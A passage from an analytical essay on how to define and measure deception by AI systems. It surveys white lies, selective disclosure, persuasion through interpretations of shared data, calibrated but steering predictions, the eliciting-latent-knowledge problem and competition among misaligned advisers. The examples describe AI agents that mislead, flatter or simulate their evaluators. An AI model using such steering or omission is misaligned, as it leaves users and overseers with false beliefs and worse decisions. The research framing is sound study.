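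Chakraborti and colleagues require every edit to agree with the robot's own model. They note that without this rule, the robot could offer explanations it knew to be false. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes such a case. Two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake, and one asks why the other is taking a roundabout route. Rubble has blocked the direct route in several places, and the roundabout route makes sense only to someone who knows about all of them. Instead of giving this true explanation, the second teammate could say that one door is blocked, which is false but explains the route at once.

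This white lie meets every requirement for an explanation in model reconciliation except truth. It is short, and it makes the plan the best one in the listener's model. Both teammates now agree about the route, but the listener has a new false belief about the building. If she later has to guide survivors out, she may steer them away from a usable door.

*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) gives a more everyday example, in which a personal assistant tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. Again, the AI acts for the user's benefit but makes their beliefs less accurate.

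A robot can find a lie with the same kind of search it uses to find an honest explanation. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out that a robot has many more possible edits to the person's beliefs to consider when its explanations don't have to be true, so telling the truth may take less computation. This difference probably protected people better against lies from the planning robots of the time than it does against lies from language models, which can produce a plausible explanation without searching through a formal model.

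An explanation can follow the rule and still give an incomplete picture. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that a minimal explanation could itself count as a lie by omission when it is short only because it relies on false beliefs the listener still holds. The Fetch explanation does this, since it works only while the user is unaware of the torso. The flattering bot also says nothing false, but it selects true facts in a way that leaves someone poorly informed.

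People disagree about whether such lies are acceptable. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online about the earthquake case and several others. Across the cases, most respondents were either clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate for the team's benefit. About 60% approved of telling the white lie to a robot. Support for telling it to a human fell once respondents learned that the teammate would probably find out.

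### A persuader who interprets public data

Someone can also change another person's beliefs without hiding, selecting or inventing evidence. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), a persuader and a receiver have the same data, and the persuader proposes an interpretation of it, which specifies how likely the data would be in each possible state of the world. Of the interpretations she has heard, the receiver adopts the one that makes the data most likely, given her prior about the state.

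Suppose an investor is judging an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. She starts by considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In fact, the same rate applies to all five startups, so the next one has a 57% chance of success. But the entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups are relevant. On that interpretation, the chance is 80%.

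The false interpretation also fits the data better. If the success rate never changed, the probability of this exact record is 1/60, or 1.7%. If it changed after the second startup, the probability is 1/12, or 8.3%. The investor therefore adopts the entrepreneur's interpretation, even though she has considered the true one.

The investor's expected Brier score is 0.297, compared with 0.245 if she had kept the true interpretation. She would have scored 0.25 by ignoring the record and saying 50%, so she would have done better without any data, unlike the receiver in Bayesian persuasion.

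Exchanging evidence solved the two-coin problem, but it does not help here because the investor and the entrepreneur already have the same evidence. If the entrepreneur sincerely believes his own story, their real beliefs also agree, and anyone who pooled their evidence and interpreted it according to that story would arrive at 80% too. This resembles the case of the bridge tester with crossed wires, except that one party supplied the faulty interpretation of the evidence.

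The result relies on the strong assumption that the receiver judges each interpretation only by how well it fits the record, and ignores that the entrepreneur chose it after seeing the record. A full Bayesian would also consider how plausible the change was beforehand. If she had thought there was a 5% chance of a change at exactly that point, the record would raise it to about 21%, and she would put the next startup's chance of success at 62%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold qualitatively when receivers average over interpretations in this way or are more skeptical of biased persuaders. In this example, though, averaging removes most of the persuader's gain.

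Even the more trusting receiver won't believe every interpretation. When an interpretation fits the data well, the data is unsurprising and gives her little reason to change her mind. For example, nobody can persuade her that one successful free throw reveals the next great basketball player, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Persuaders can change her beliefs the most when the true interpretation fits badly, as it often does when the data is very random. More data can make her easier to persuade, because a longer record offers more places to claim that something changed.

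Competition between persuaders does not reliably favour the truth either. Each persuader has to offer an interpretation that fits at least as well as a rival's, which pushes all of them towards stories that explain the past too neatly. In the extreme case, a persuader says that the entrepreneur's record was inevitable whatever his ability. This story fits the record perfectly and leaves the investor's belief at her original 50%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader who wants the receiver to have accurate beliefs may do better with a false interpretation that leads to those beliefs, because a competitor could easily offer one that fits better than the true interpretation. This is a problem for AI safety via debate if the judge chooses between explanations by how well they fit the known facts.

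A persuader can also influence several people more effectively with private messages than with one public message, because people with different priors find different stories convincing. Chatbots already talk to each user separately, so they can offer each one a different interpretation of the same facts.

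## The case for requiring that beliefs be correct

An AI can persuade an engineer that her bridge is safe, and so get her to agree with the AI or approve of its work, but persuading her does not make the bridge safe. Under the correctness criterion, an AI can therefore do well only by moving a person's beliefs closer to the facts. A few facts do depend on what people believe, as when a rumour that a bank will fail starts a run on it.

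Requiring that beliefs be correct also catches failures that other checks miss. When the bridge tester had crossed wires, only outcomes could reveal the engineer's error. The same was true of the investor's error in accepting the entrepreneur's story about his startups.

### Rules about statements and rules about beliefs

Evans and colleagues apply a standard of correctness to what an AI says, not to what its listeners come to believe. A rule against damaging falsehoods would require someone to trace the consequences of each statement, and it would miss cases where listeners never discovered the deception. Since nobody knows every truth, they propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods". A statement falls in this category if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI of the time could have recognized this, regardless of why the AI made it.

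"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) treats truthfulness and alignment as separate research problems. It defines an aligned AI as one motivated to help a particular person or organization achieve its goals. Such an AI might lie to outsiders on that person's or organization's behalf, while a truthful AI might pursue goals nobody wants without stating a falsehood. According to the paper, progress on one problem should still help with the other, partly because people could ask a powerful truthful system which actions would be aligned.

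Their standard is deliberately narrow. It allows an AI to stay silent, and to mislead people with true statements, because they consider a ban on misleading too vague to enforce. Users can partly close this gap, but only if they think to ask the AI whether a knowledgeable third party would judge that it had misled them. A misleading AI would then have to admit it, refuse to answer, or say something false.

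Rules about statements and rules about beliefs can also conflict. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender who wants the receiver's estimate to be high and incurs separate penalties for lying and deception. The lying penalty grows with the distance between the message and the literal truth, while the deception penalty grows with the distance between the receiver's belief and the sender's own.

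The two penalties differ because language is imperfect. For example, a job applicant's grades reflect luck as well as ability. Suppose luck varies as much as ability does, and the applicant knows how much each contributed to her grades. The table applies Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas to this case, scaled so that an employer who heard nothing would have an expected squared error of 1.

| Weight on lying | Weight on deception | Average exaggeration | Employer's expected squared error |
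|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

With a heavier penalty for lying, the applicant's report stays close to her actual grades, even where they reflect luck. A heavier penalty for deception leads her to correct for luck, which makes her report less literally true but more informative to the employer, who expects some exaggeration and subtracts it.

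*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a similar conflict in an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells, and practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. Some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Others saw well-calibrated probabilities or only its verdicts. When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated than before, and their calibration error had fallen by about a third. Requiring the AI's own statements to be well calibrated would have ruled out the only display that improved the novices' calibration.

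### Deception in causal games

A definition of deception can combine the listener's false belief with the speaker's aims. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use one that Ward had developed with other colleagues. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of what influences each agent's decisions and payoffs. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if three conditions hold:

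1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about the claim.
3. S does not believe the claim.

The definition of beliefs and intentions is based on behaviour, so applying it doesn't require looking inside an AI. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if it would be willing to change its policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

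In their example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 if T doesn't attack, and separately gains 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

A weak S deceives T about whether S is strong. S defends in order to prevent an attack, because it would retreat and earn 3 instead of 2 if T were never going to attack. T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. S does not share this belief, because it has observed that it is weak.

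T is well calibrated in putting the probability that S is strong at 0.9, but this counts as a false belief under the definition because of how T acts. By the same reasoning, the judge in the prosecutor's courtroom has a false belief about each innocent person she convicts, although she puts the probability of guilt at only 0.5. When the same investigation leads her to convict someone guilty, she has no false belief, so there is no deception under the definition, even though the prosecutor steered her in the same way.

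It also misses steering that keeps someone undecided. Suppose the engineer would close a bridge she knew was unsafe, leave open one she knew was safe, and pay for another inspection if she was unsure. An AI that profits from inspections withholds its test result, so she remains 50% confident that the bridge is safe and orders an inspection. She isn't acting as though she had seen that the bridge was safe, or that it was unsafe, so she has no false belief about its condition and the AI has not deceived her.

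Developers could prevent deception by training S as if it had no influence on T, but this would also prevent S from teaching T anything. Sahbane and colleagues show this with a second game, in which S can gain only by influencing T's guess about a number. An agent trained as if it had no influence learned nothing useful. With a "shield" that rejected only deceptive policies, the agent learned to report the number honestly.

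### Choosing a score and deciding what to average

A correctness test needs a way to score beliefs, and reasonable-sounding rules can fail. Suppose a patient has illness A, and her doctor considers A, B and C equally likely. A scan correctly rules out C, so the probabilities of A and B each rise to 1/2. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any state other than the true one. By that rule the scan is misleading, because it raised the probability of B. The Brier score, for which lower is better, handles the case better because its sum over the three illnesses falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

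The patient can end up worse off even when the score improves. If the doctor now treats her for B, and that treatment is dangerous for people with A, the scan has harmed her. In a later talk, *Deception and Damage* (2023), Sobel shows that one belief is more deceptive than another, in a given sense, exactly when it is more damaging for everyone whose preferences belong to a corresponding family. For the strongest sense, the family includes all possible preferences. A score that ranks every pair of beliefs therefore has to assume something about the listener's preferences.

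An evaluator must also decide whether to score single beliefs or averages. *Formalizing Deception*, a forum post, describes an innocent murder suspect. If he truthfully admits that he was the last person seen with the victim, the investigator's belief moves away from the truth, so a test of single beliefs counts the admission as deceptive. He would pass the same test by inventing a convincing alibi, because that moves her belief towards the truth. The process criterion covers whether true beliefs produced by bad means are acceptable.

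Averaging over many suspects deals with both problems. Evidence about who was last seen with a victim improves an investigator's judgments overall, while false alibis make those judgments worse if guilty people use them too. But an average can also hide the people whom an AI misleads, just as it can hide the prosecutor's innocent defendants.

### The choice of baseline

To determine whether an AI improved someone's beliefs, an evaluator must choose what to compare those beliefs with. Suppose 40% of a dealer's used cars have a hidden fault, and the dealer's AI knows which ones. It mentions only the half of these faults that a buyer would notice on a test drive. The buyer takes its silence to mean that a car is sound.

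| What the buyer relies on | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Only the 40% rate | 0.24 |
| The AI, taking silence to mean the car is sound | 0.20 |
| Her own test drive | 0.15 |
| Everything the AI knows | 0 |

The AI passes if the baseline is no information, because the faults it reveals improve the buyer's score more than its silence worsens her score. It fails if the baseline is what she would have found out without the AI, and it fails by a wider margin if the baseline is everything the AI knew.

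A weak baseline also makes the flattering chatbot that states only true facts look good. In the long run, it leaves about 15% of trusting users almost certain of a falsehood and nearly all the others almost certain of the truth. Their average Brier score is therefore about 0.15, which is better than the 0.25 they would have if they had never used it. An evaluator would see the damage only by comparing it with an impartial bot, which would bring the score below 0.01.

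The no-information baseline can also fail to detect the loss of a useful signal. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical predator that imitates its prey's mating signal. Once the prey has adapted, the signal no longer favours either a mate or a predator as the explanation, so it doesn't move the prey's belief in the wrong direction. Comparing that belief with the prior therefore shows no deception, although the prey has lost a reliable way to find mates.

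Comparing the listener's belief with everything the sender knew is the best way to detect selective reporting. Bertomeu and Cheynel's deception penalty uses this kind of baseline, comparing the listener's belief with the sender's own. But this baseline is very demanding, because an AI that knows a great deal can't tell a user all of it, and some of it may be private. By contrast, Evans and colleagues' narrow standard almost never requires an AI to disclose any particular fact.

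Requiring only that beliefs agree also favours an AI that avoids finding things out. The prosecutor passes even when measured against everything he knew, because the judge ends up knowing it too. An evaluator could instead ask what the prosecutor might have found out with similar effort. That question is reasonable for a prosecutor with a few standard tests to choose from, but it is much harder to answer for an AI agent that could have opened any of a thousand files.

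### Two questions about one house

A test must also specify which beliefs count. Suppose a buyer will purchase a house only if she is at least 80% sure that the roof is sound and the basement is dry. She thinks the roof is 50% likely to be sound and the basement 90% likely to be dry, and treats the two as independent. The roof is in fact sound but the basement floods, and the seller's AI knows both facts. It proves to her that the roof is sound and doesn't mention the basement, and she suspects nothing.

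| Question | Her belief before | Her belief after | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the roof sound? | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Is the basement dry? | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Are both true? | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

If an evaluator adds up the errors on the first two questions, the total falls from 1.06 to 0.81 and the AI passes. Neither belief has become less accurate. But the buyer's decision depends on the third question, and her error on it has quadrupled. She now buys a house that floods, which she would not have done before the conversation.

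Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, add up errors in this way with a measure called "belief misalignment", which compares the listener's error across several features before and after a conversation. One of their scenarios is also a house sale, with five features. In their tests, belief misalignment matched human judgments of deception more closely than existing measures did, including counts of false statements. They then used reinforcement learning to reduce deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. Their results support scoring the listener's beliefs instead of individual statements, but the seller's AI in the earlier example would pass if the measure covered only the roof and the basement.

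An earlier definition would count it as deceptive. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) calls a speaker deceptive if the listener does worse than she would have done by acting on her prior beliefs. This can be measured by the accuracy of her beliefs, the results of her actions, or both. The paper leaves open whether a speaker is deceptive if the listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but improve on the points that matter to her decision. The house example raises the reverse problem, in which beliefs improve overall but get worse on the points that matter to the decision.

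The causal-game definition also counts the AI as deceptive, although everything it said was true. The buyer acts as though she had seen that the basement was dry, the AI knows that it wasn't, and the AI chose what to say in order to make her buy. The definition requires the buyer to have a false belief, but it doesn't require the AI to have caused that belief.

Averaging would hide the problem again. If one house in ten floods and the AI never mentions basements, its buyers are still well calibrated about flooded basements. Learning about the roof also makes their beliefs about the third question more accurate on average. We can see that the AI failed them only by comparing their beliefs with what it knew.

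### Calibrated predictions that steer

A sender can steer a rational receiver's beliefs with perfectly calibrated predictions. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every signal in Bayesian persuasion corresponds to a perfectly calibrated predictor that produces the same distribution of beliefs, and that every such predictor corresponds to a signal. Calibration is an attractive test because an evaluator can check it against outcomes without knowing how a predictor works, but requiring perfect calibration rules out none of the ways a sender could steer a rational receiver.

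*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) gives an example that shows how much freedom calibration leaves a predictor. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, and an event happens 30% of the time in the first and 90% of the time in the second. A predictor that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that states 30% for the first kind and 90% for the second. Now suppose that the event is a boiler failure, that customers replace a boiler if they believe its chance of failing is at least 60%, and that the predictor belongs to a company that sells boilers. The company does best to state 60% every time, because all its customers then buy new boilers. If it told them what it knew, only half would.

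The company can persuade more customers if its predictions are allowed a small error. If customers act only when the stated probability is at least 65%, a perfectly calibrated predictor can persuade at most about 86% of them, by grouping all the bad boilers with most of the good ones. If the company may be off by five percentage points on average, it can state 65% every time and persuade everyone. Feng and Tang find that when a sender is allowed some error and its payoff depends only on the prediction, its best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones, and stays calibrated in between. In one of their examples, though, the user does better when the sender is allowed some error than when it must be perfectly calibrated.

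A sender doesn't need to know the prior to steer in this way. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a steering predictor from past data. The predictor only has to be decision calibrated, meaning that its predictions are right on average across the cases in which they lead the user to take a given action. For a single user, the learned predictor does almost as well for the sender as the best comparable predictor designed with full knowledge of the prior. The user also has no reason to switch to a rule such as "repair the boiler whenever the prediction would lead me to replace it", because the predictions are right on average in the cases where she would apply the rule.

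The boiler company's customers would have a Brier score of 0.24 when 0.15 was possible (lower is more accurate). But an evaluator can't know this without knowing what the company's model could distinguish. Checking calibration doesn't require that knowledge, which makes it possible to steer customers without failing the check.

### When the overseer does not know the truth

The most serious practical objection is that the people overseeing an AI may not know what is true. The AI may know facts that they can't observe, and they can't reward correct answers that they can't recognize. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

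*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes a distinction between two things that an AI might learn from training on human feedback. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. If the judge is always right during training, the two give the same answers and receive the same rewards.

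*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, all correctly, so the AI could fit them equally well by learning to report whether code is correct or by learning to predict her labels. Later, the AI sees code with a bug too subtle for her to find. It will call the code incorrect if it learned to report correctness, but correct if it learned to predict her labels.

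They prove two results about such cases. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, then any AI that performs optimally across all conditions will simulate the evaluator, because honest answers sometimes lose reward. If she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest AI or a simulator. The second result applies to training that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable AIs. It shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings.

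This objection is stronger against using correctness as a test than against using it as a definition. If the engineer can't find the bug, she can't score the AI's answer, but the answer is still wrong. The agreement criterion handles this case worse, because a human simulator would satisfy it perfectly by giving the engineer the answer she already believes.

Some evidence also suggests that researchers can recover what an AI knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that track truth without using labelled examples. It proposes training a model with evaluators of varying reliability, telling it how reliable each one is, and then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This approach is sensible, but the training includes no ideal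 evaluator, so it is unclear how the model will extrapolate to one, which is the problem Friedl and colleagues raised. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had more direct success in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where they helped auditors uncover facts that models used but denied knowing. However, the researchers had planted those facts and could check the answers.

### Disputes without an agreed fact

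The other objection is that some questions may have no agreed answer even in principle. A Brier score compares a belief with an outcome, and no outcome will ever settle whether a country should permit assisted dying. Even philosophers who think there are moral facts disagree about what they are, so an evaluator who scored moral beliefs would in practice be measuring how closely they matched her own.

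Evans and colleagues suggest a partial answer for questions that evaluators can't settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment. They would penalize overconfident claims but allow an AI to defend any view with suitable caveats. It could even argue that the Earth is flat, provided it acknowledged that almost every scientist disagrees. An AI could also report facts that people can check, such as what surveys of economists have found. People can likewise check what an AI says about the factual parts of a moral dispute, such as how many people have used an existing assisted dying law and what safeguards the law contains.

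Still, someone has to decide which questions are settled, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture whatever body does this and use it for censorship or propaganda. They suggest that the body should aim only to prevent egregious falsehoods, keep revising its judgments, and leave AI systems free to propose unconventional views. These safeguards would reduce the danger but leave many contested claims unjudged. And if an AI changes someone's moral view without changing any of their factual beliefs, the correctness criterion cannot determine whether that influence was acceptable.

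## The case for asking whether people decide better

People mostly form beliefs in order to act on them. The house buyer who learned that her roof was sound had more accurate beliefs, but she bought a house that floods. The correctness criterion can catch this failure only if someone specifies which of her beliefs count. Under the decision criterion, a belief counts to the extent that it affects how well she achieves her own goals.

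*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) turns this idea into a measure and applies it to the explanations that AI systems give for their predictions. The value of a signal for a decision is the best expected payoff anyone could achieve with it, minus the best anyone could achieve without it. An explanation that couldn't improve any decision has no value by this measure, even if people learn a lot from it.

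The measure weighs errors by their consequences. It also flags the AI that kept an engineer undecided about a bridge so that she would pay for another inspection, because she spent money unnecessarily. Because the measure uses each person's own goals, two patients can make opposite choices about the same risky operation and both decide well.

### Why free information never hurts a rational receiver

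In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take pictures only in fine weather.

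Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him if the weather is fine and −5 if it rains, and he puts the chance of fine weather at 40%. Going is worth 1 on average and staying at home is worth 0, so he goes. Now suppose he can first hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time. The cases in which it predicts fine weather contribute 2.6 to the expected payoff from going, and the cases in which it predicts rain contribute −1.6. If he ignores the forecast and always goes, his expected payoff is the sum of the two, which is 1. If he goes only when it predicts fine weather, his expected payoff is 2.6.

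The general proof works the same way. Let g(k, j) be what action j contributes to the expected payoff in the cases where the evidence turns out to be k. Someone who looks at the evidence can choose the best action for each k, while someone who doesn't must choose one action for all of them. The first sum below is therefore at least as large as the second:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

### How little the guarantee promises

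Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero when the same action remains best whatever the evidence turns out to be. For example, a forecast that is right only 55% of the time moves the photographer's estimate of fine weather to 45% or 35%. He goes either way, because he needs only a one-in-three chance to make the trip worthwhile.

| What the photographer hears | When he goes | Expected payoff |
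|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 1.00 |
| A forecast that is right 80% of the time | When it predicts fine weather | 2.60 |
| A forecast that is right 55% of the time | Always | 1.00 |
| The same 55% forecast, if he overreacts to it | When it predicts fine weather | 0.85 |

A sender who wants to steer someone often aims for a gain of zero. The judge's verdicts, for example, were right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's investigation. The guarantee also uses the weakest baseline, deciding on the prior alone.

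The last row of the table shows that the guarantee can fail for someone who doesn't update by Bayes' rule. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds that overreaction can make some information worse than none, even when there are only two actions, because the person abandons a good default too readily. But *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion does not hurt one kind of non-Bayesian receiver. A sender who misjudges the receiver's bias may still push her into actions that are bad for them both.

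Skyrms points out that the guarantee also assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't change the facts, as it does when someone checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The person must also be certain that she will update correctly and then choose the best action. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee can fail in games, where other people may respond to what she has learned. With AI systems, the most important assumption is probably that she understands the signal. A user who thinks a flattering chatbot is impartial expects to benefit from its replies but may not.

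### What a misaligned AI leaves the receiver

Yachbes and Tardos work out, for a simple model, how much a rational receiver can gain from an AI that is trying to steer her, given that she can't lose. The state is a string of n bits. The receiver guesses every bit and earns a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the whole string and earns a point each time she guesses 1, whether or not she is right.

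For example, a repair shop's AI might inspect n parts of a car. The owner wants to replace only the faulty parts, while the shop wants to sell her as many parts as possible. She knows how the AI chooses its messages, and she replaces a part if it is at least 50% likely to be faulty.

Let R₀ be the number of parts she would get right on average from the prior alone. Let R_max be the most she can get right under any signal that is optimal for the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

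R_max ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

A perfect score is n, so the AI's best signal can raise her score at most halfway to n. She can expect to get at least half the parts right without help, so R_max is at most 3/2 of R₀. If she would get 90% right alone, the signal can raise that to at most 95%.

The proof starts from a conflict between the two scores. The owner and the AI can each score a point on a faulty part, but only one of them can score on a sound part, because she scores by keeping it and the AI scores if she replaces it. If a part is faulty with probability p, their combined expected score for it is therefore at most 1 + p, so her own expected score is at most 1 + p minus the AI's.

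Yachbes and Tardos describe a signal that always earns the AI a good score. The AI draws a second, fake string at random from the prior and shows the owner both strings without telling her which is real. She considers them equally likely to be real, so she replaces every part that either string marks as faulty. The probability that she replaces a given part is therefore 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p².

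With its best signal, the AI must earn at least as much in total as it does with this one. Subtracting 2p − p² from 1 + p leaves the owner with 1 − p + p². From the prior alone, she would have scored the larger of p and 1 − p, and 1 − p + p² is at most halfway from that score to 1. Summing over all the parts gives the bound.

The result is an upper limit on what the receiver gets from a misaligned sender's optimal signal. She is guaranteed only R₀, which she could get by ignoring the AI. She may get less than R_max, which assumes that when several signals are equally good for the AI, it picks the one that is best for her.

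If the parts fail independently, she gains nothing, because the AI can treat each part as a separate case and use the prosecutor's signal on every part that she would otherwise keep. She makes as many mistakes as before, but now they all favour the shop. Her gain is also small if the parts fail almost independently. If every combination of working and failed parts is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, she gains at most 0.05n, or one part in 20.

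Correlated bits can help her because one message affects her beliefs about several bits, and a message that leads her to the guess the AI wants on one bit may lead her away from it on another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example. If the AI could steer her guess on each bit separately, it would get her to guess 1 on an average of 5.8 bits. The correlations reduce that average to 5, and she gains exactly the 0.8 difference.

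| What the receiver relies on in the six-bit example | Correct guesses out of 6 |
|---|---|
| The prior alone | 3.10 |
| The AI's optimal signal | 3.90 |
| The most that the general bound would allow | 4.55 |
| Full disclosure | 6.00 |

Her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. The best possible general limit therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and nobody has yet determined where.

### Handing over the decision

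A user can also let an AI decide for her. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) notes that, from an alignment perspective, the theorem about free information means that a Bayesian trusts a better-informed version of herself. An AI may be better informed than its user, but it is not a version of her, and its values may differ from hers.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when Alice should delegate a decision to Bob even if he is imperfectly aligned with her. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get 0. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding. If he shared her values, he would get her 2.33 on average. But he values the contents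 at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens boxes he should leave and leaves boxes he should open. With him deciding, she gets 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2 she gets on her own.

To justify delegating every decision to an agent, Alice needs much more than for it to be better informed. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, across a rich enough range of decisions, she should always be willing to delegate only if the agent shares any preference between actions that she would have after learning its beliefs and values. This is again a form of agreement, but with the views she would hold after learning the agent's, not her current ones. The condition also concerns what is rational from her point of view, so someone who trusts an AI by mistake can satisfy it.

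Letting an AI make only some kinds of decisions requires less than letting it make all of them. Suppose Alice thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. An AI will say that rain is either 60% or 40% likely. Alice considers the AI far too cautious and is sure that it will rain if the AI says 60% and stay dry if the AI says 40%. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the AI decide whether to buy. At 50 cents, for instance, the AI buys the ticket only when it is going to rain.

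They still disagree about some tickets. If the price is 90 cents and the AI's estimate is 60%, she would want to buy and the AI would refuse. This does no harm while the AI handles only ordinary tickets, because she wouldn't have bought at 90 cents on her own either. But she might also be offered a 90-cent ticket that is valid, and charged for, only if the AI's estimate is 60%. She should make that decision herself, because she expects to profit from the ticket and the AI would turn it down.

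Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the options it has that the person lacks. Even an agent that wanted to hurt Alice could be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best one. But greater reach can make delegation more dangerous, since the additional options may be much worse.

### Competition between misaligned AIs

The limit found by Yachbes and Tardos applies to a single AI. A user with several AIs may do much better, even if none of them shares her goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a condition under which competition among the AIs serves her almost as well as a perfectly aligned AI would.

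Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs, each equally likely to be the one that cures her patient. Two AIs know which drug works, and each belongs to a different drug's maker. A cure is worth 1 to everyone, and each AI gets an extra 2 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. If only one AI advised her, and she broke ties in its favour, it would do best to say nothing. She would then prescribe its drug every time and only half of her patients would recover, but the AI would get 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for telling her the truth.

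If both AIs are in the market and stay silent, at least one of them would do better by telling the doctor the truth. Together, the AIs always receive the bonus of 2, plus another 2 for every cure. If half the patients recover, they share 3 on average, so at least one AI gets 1.5 or less. That AI would get 2 by telling the truth, because the doctor would act on it whatever the other AI said. Every patient therefore gets the right drug in equilibrium, where neither AI can do better by changing its own rule.

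The example works because the two biases cancel out, so the average of the AIs' payoffs is the doctor's own payoff plus a constant. In general, the condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, plus a constant, stays within ε of the user's payoff for every action and state. In mathematical terms, her payoff function lies approximately in the convex hull of theirs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If this condition holds and a perfectly aligned AI could teach her which action is best, her expected payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what that AI would give her, even if no one knows the weights.

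The proof generalizes the argument about the two drugs. In equilibrium, no AI would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. The user would act the same way whichever AI switched, so each AI's payoff in equilibrium is at least as high as it would be if the user were fully informed. The same is true of the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, which differs from the user's own payoff by at most ε both in equilibrium and when she is fully informed.

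If the user tests all the AIs and then deals only with the best one, the guarantee no longer depends on whether an aligned AI could teach her the best action. In simulations of this version with up to six AIs, her payoff never fell below the predicted minimum and usually improved significantly when a second AI was added.

The condition fails when the AIs share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, which is sometimes the best treatment. Both companies would rather sell a drug than not, so their biases no longer cancel. With the numbers above, ε is at least 0.5. A cure is worth only 1, so the guarantee that she comes within 2ε of the best result is trivial.

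Developers might satisfy the condition without trying if they all aimed at the user's goals and missed in different directions. This could take many AIs. With 10 possible actions and 10 states, the paper's formula requires 415 independently flawed AIs for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. The flaws of real AIs may not be independent, since developers often use similar data and methods.

In a more encouraging experiment from the paper, the researchers reworded a prompt in 100 ways to create 100 AIs with slightly different views on films. The best weighted combination of these AIs matched people's average ratings with over 70% less squared error than the best single AI. A simple average did worse than the best single AI, so the condition can hold even when averaging the AIs' answers doesn't help.

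The theorem also assumes that the AIs reach an equilibrium and that the user understands the AIs' rules and responds optimally. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions are demanding, since such equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games.

### Trusting an adviser within limits

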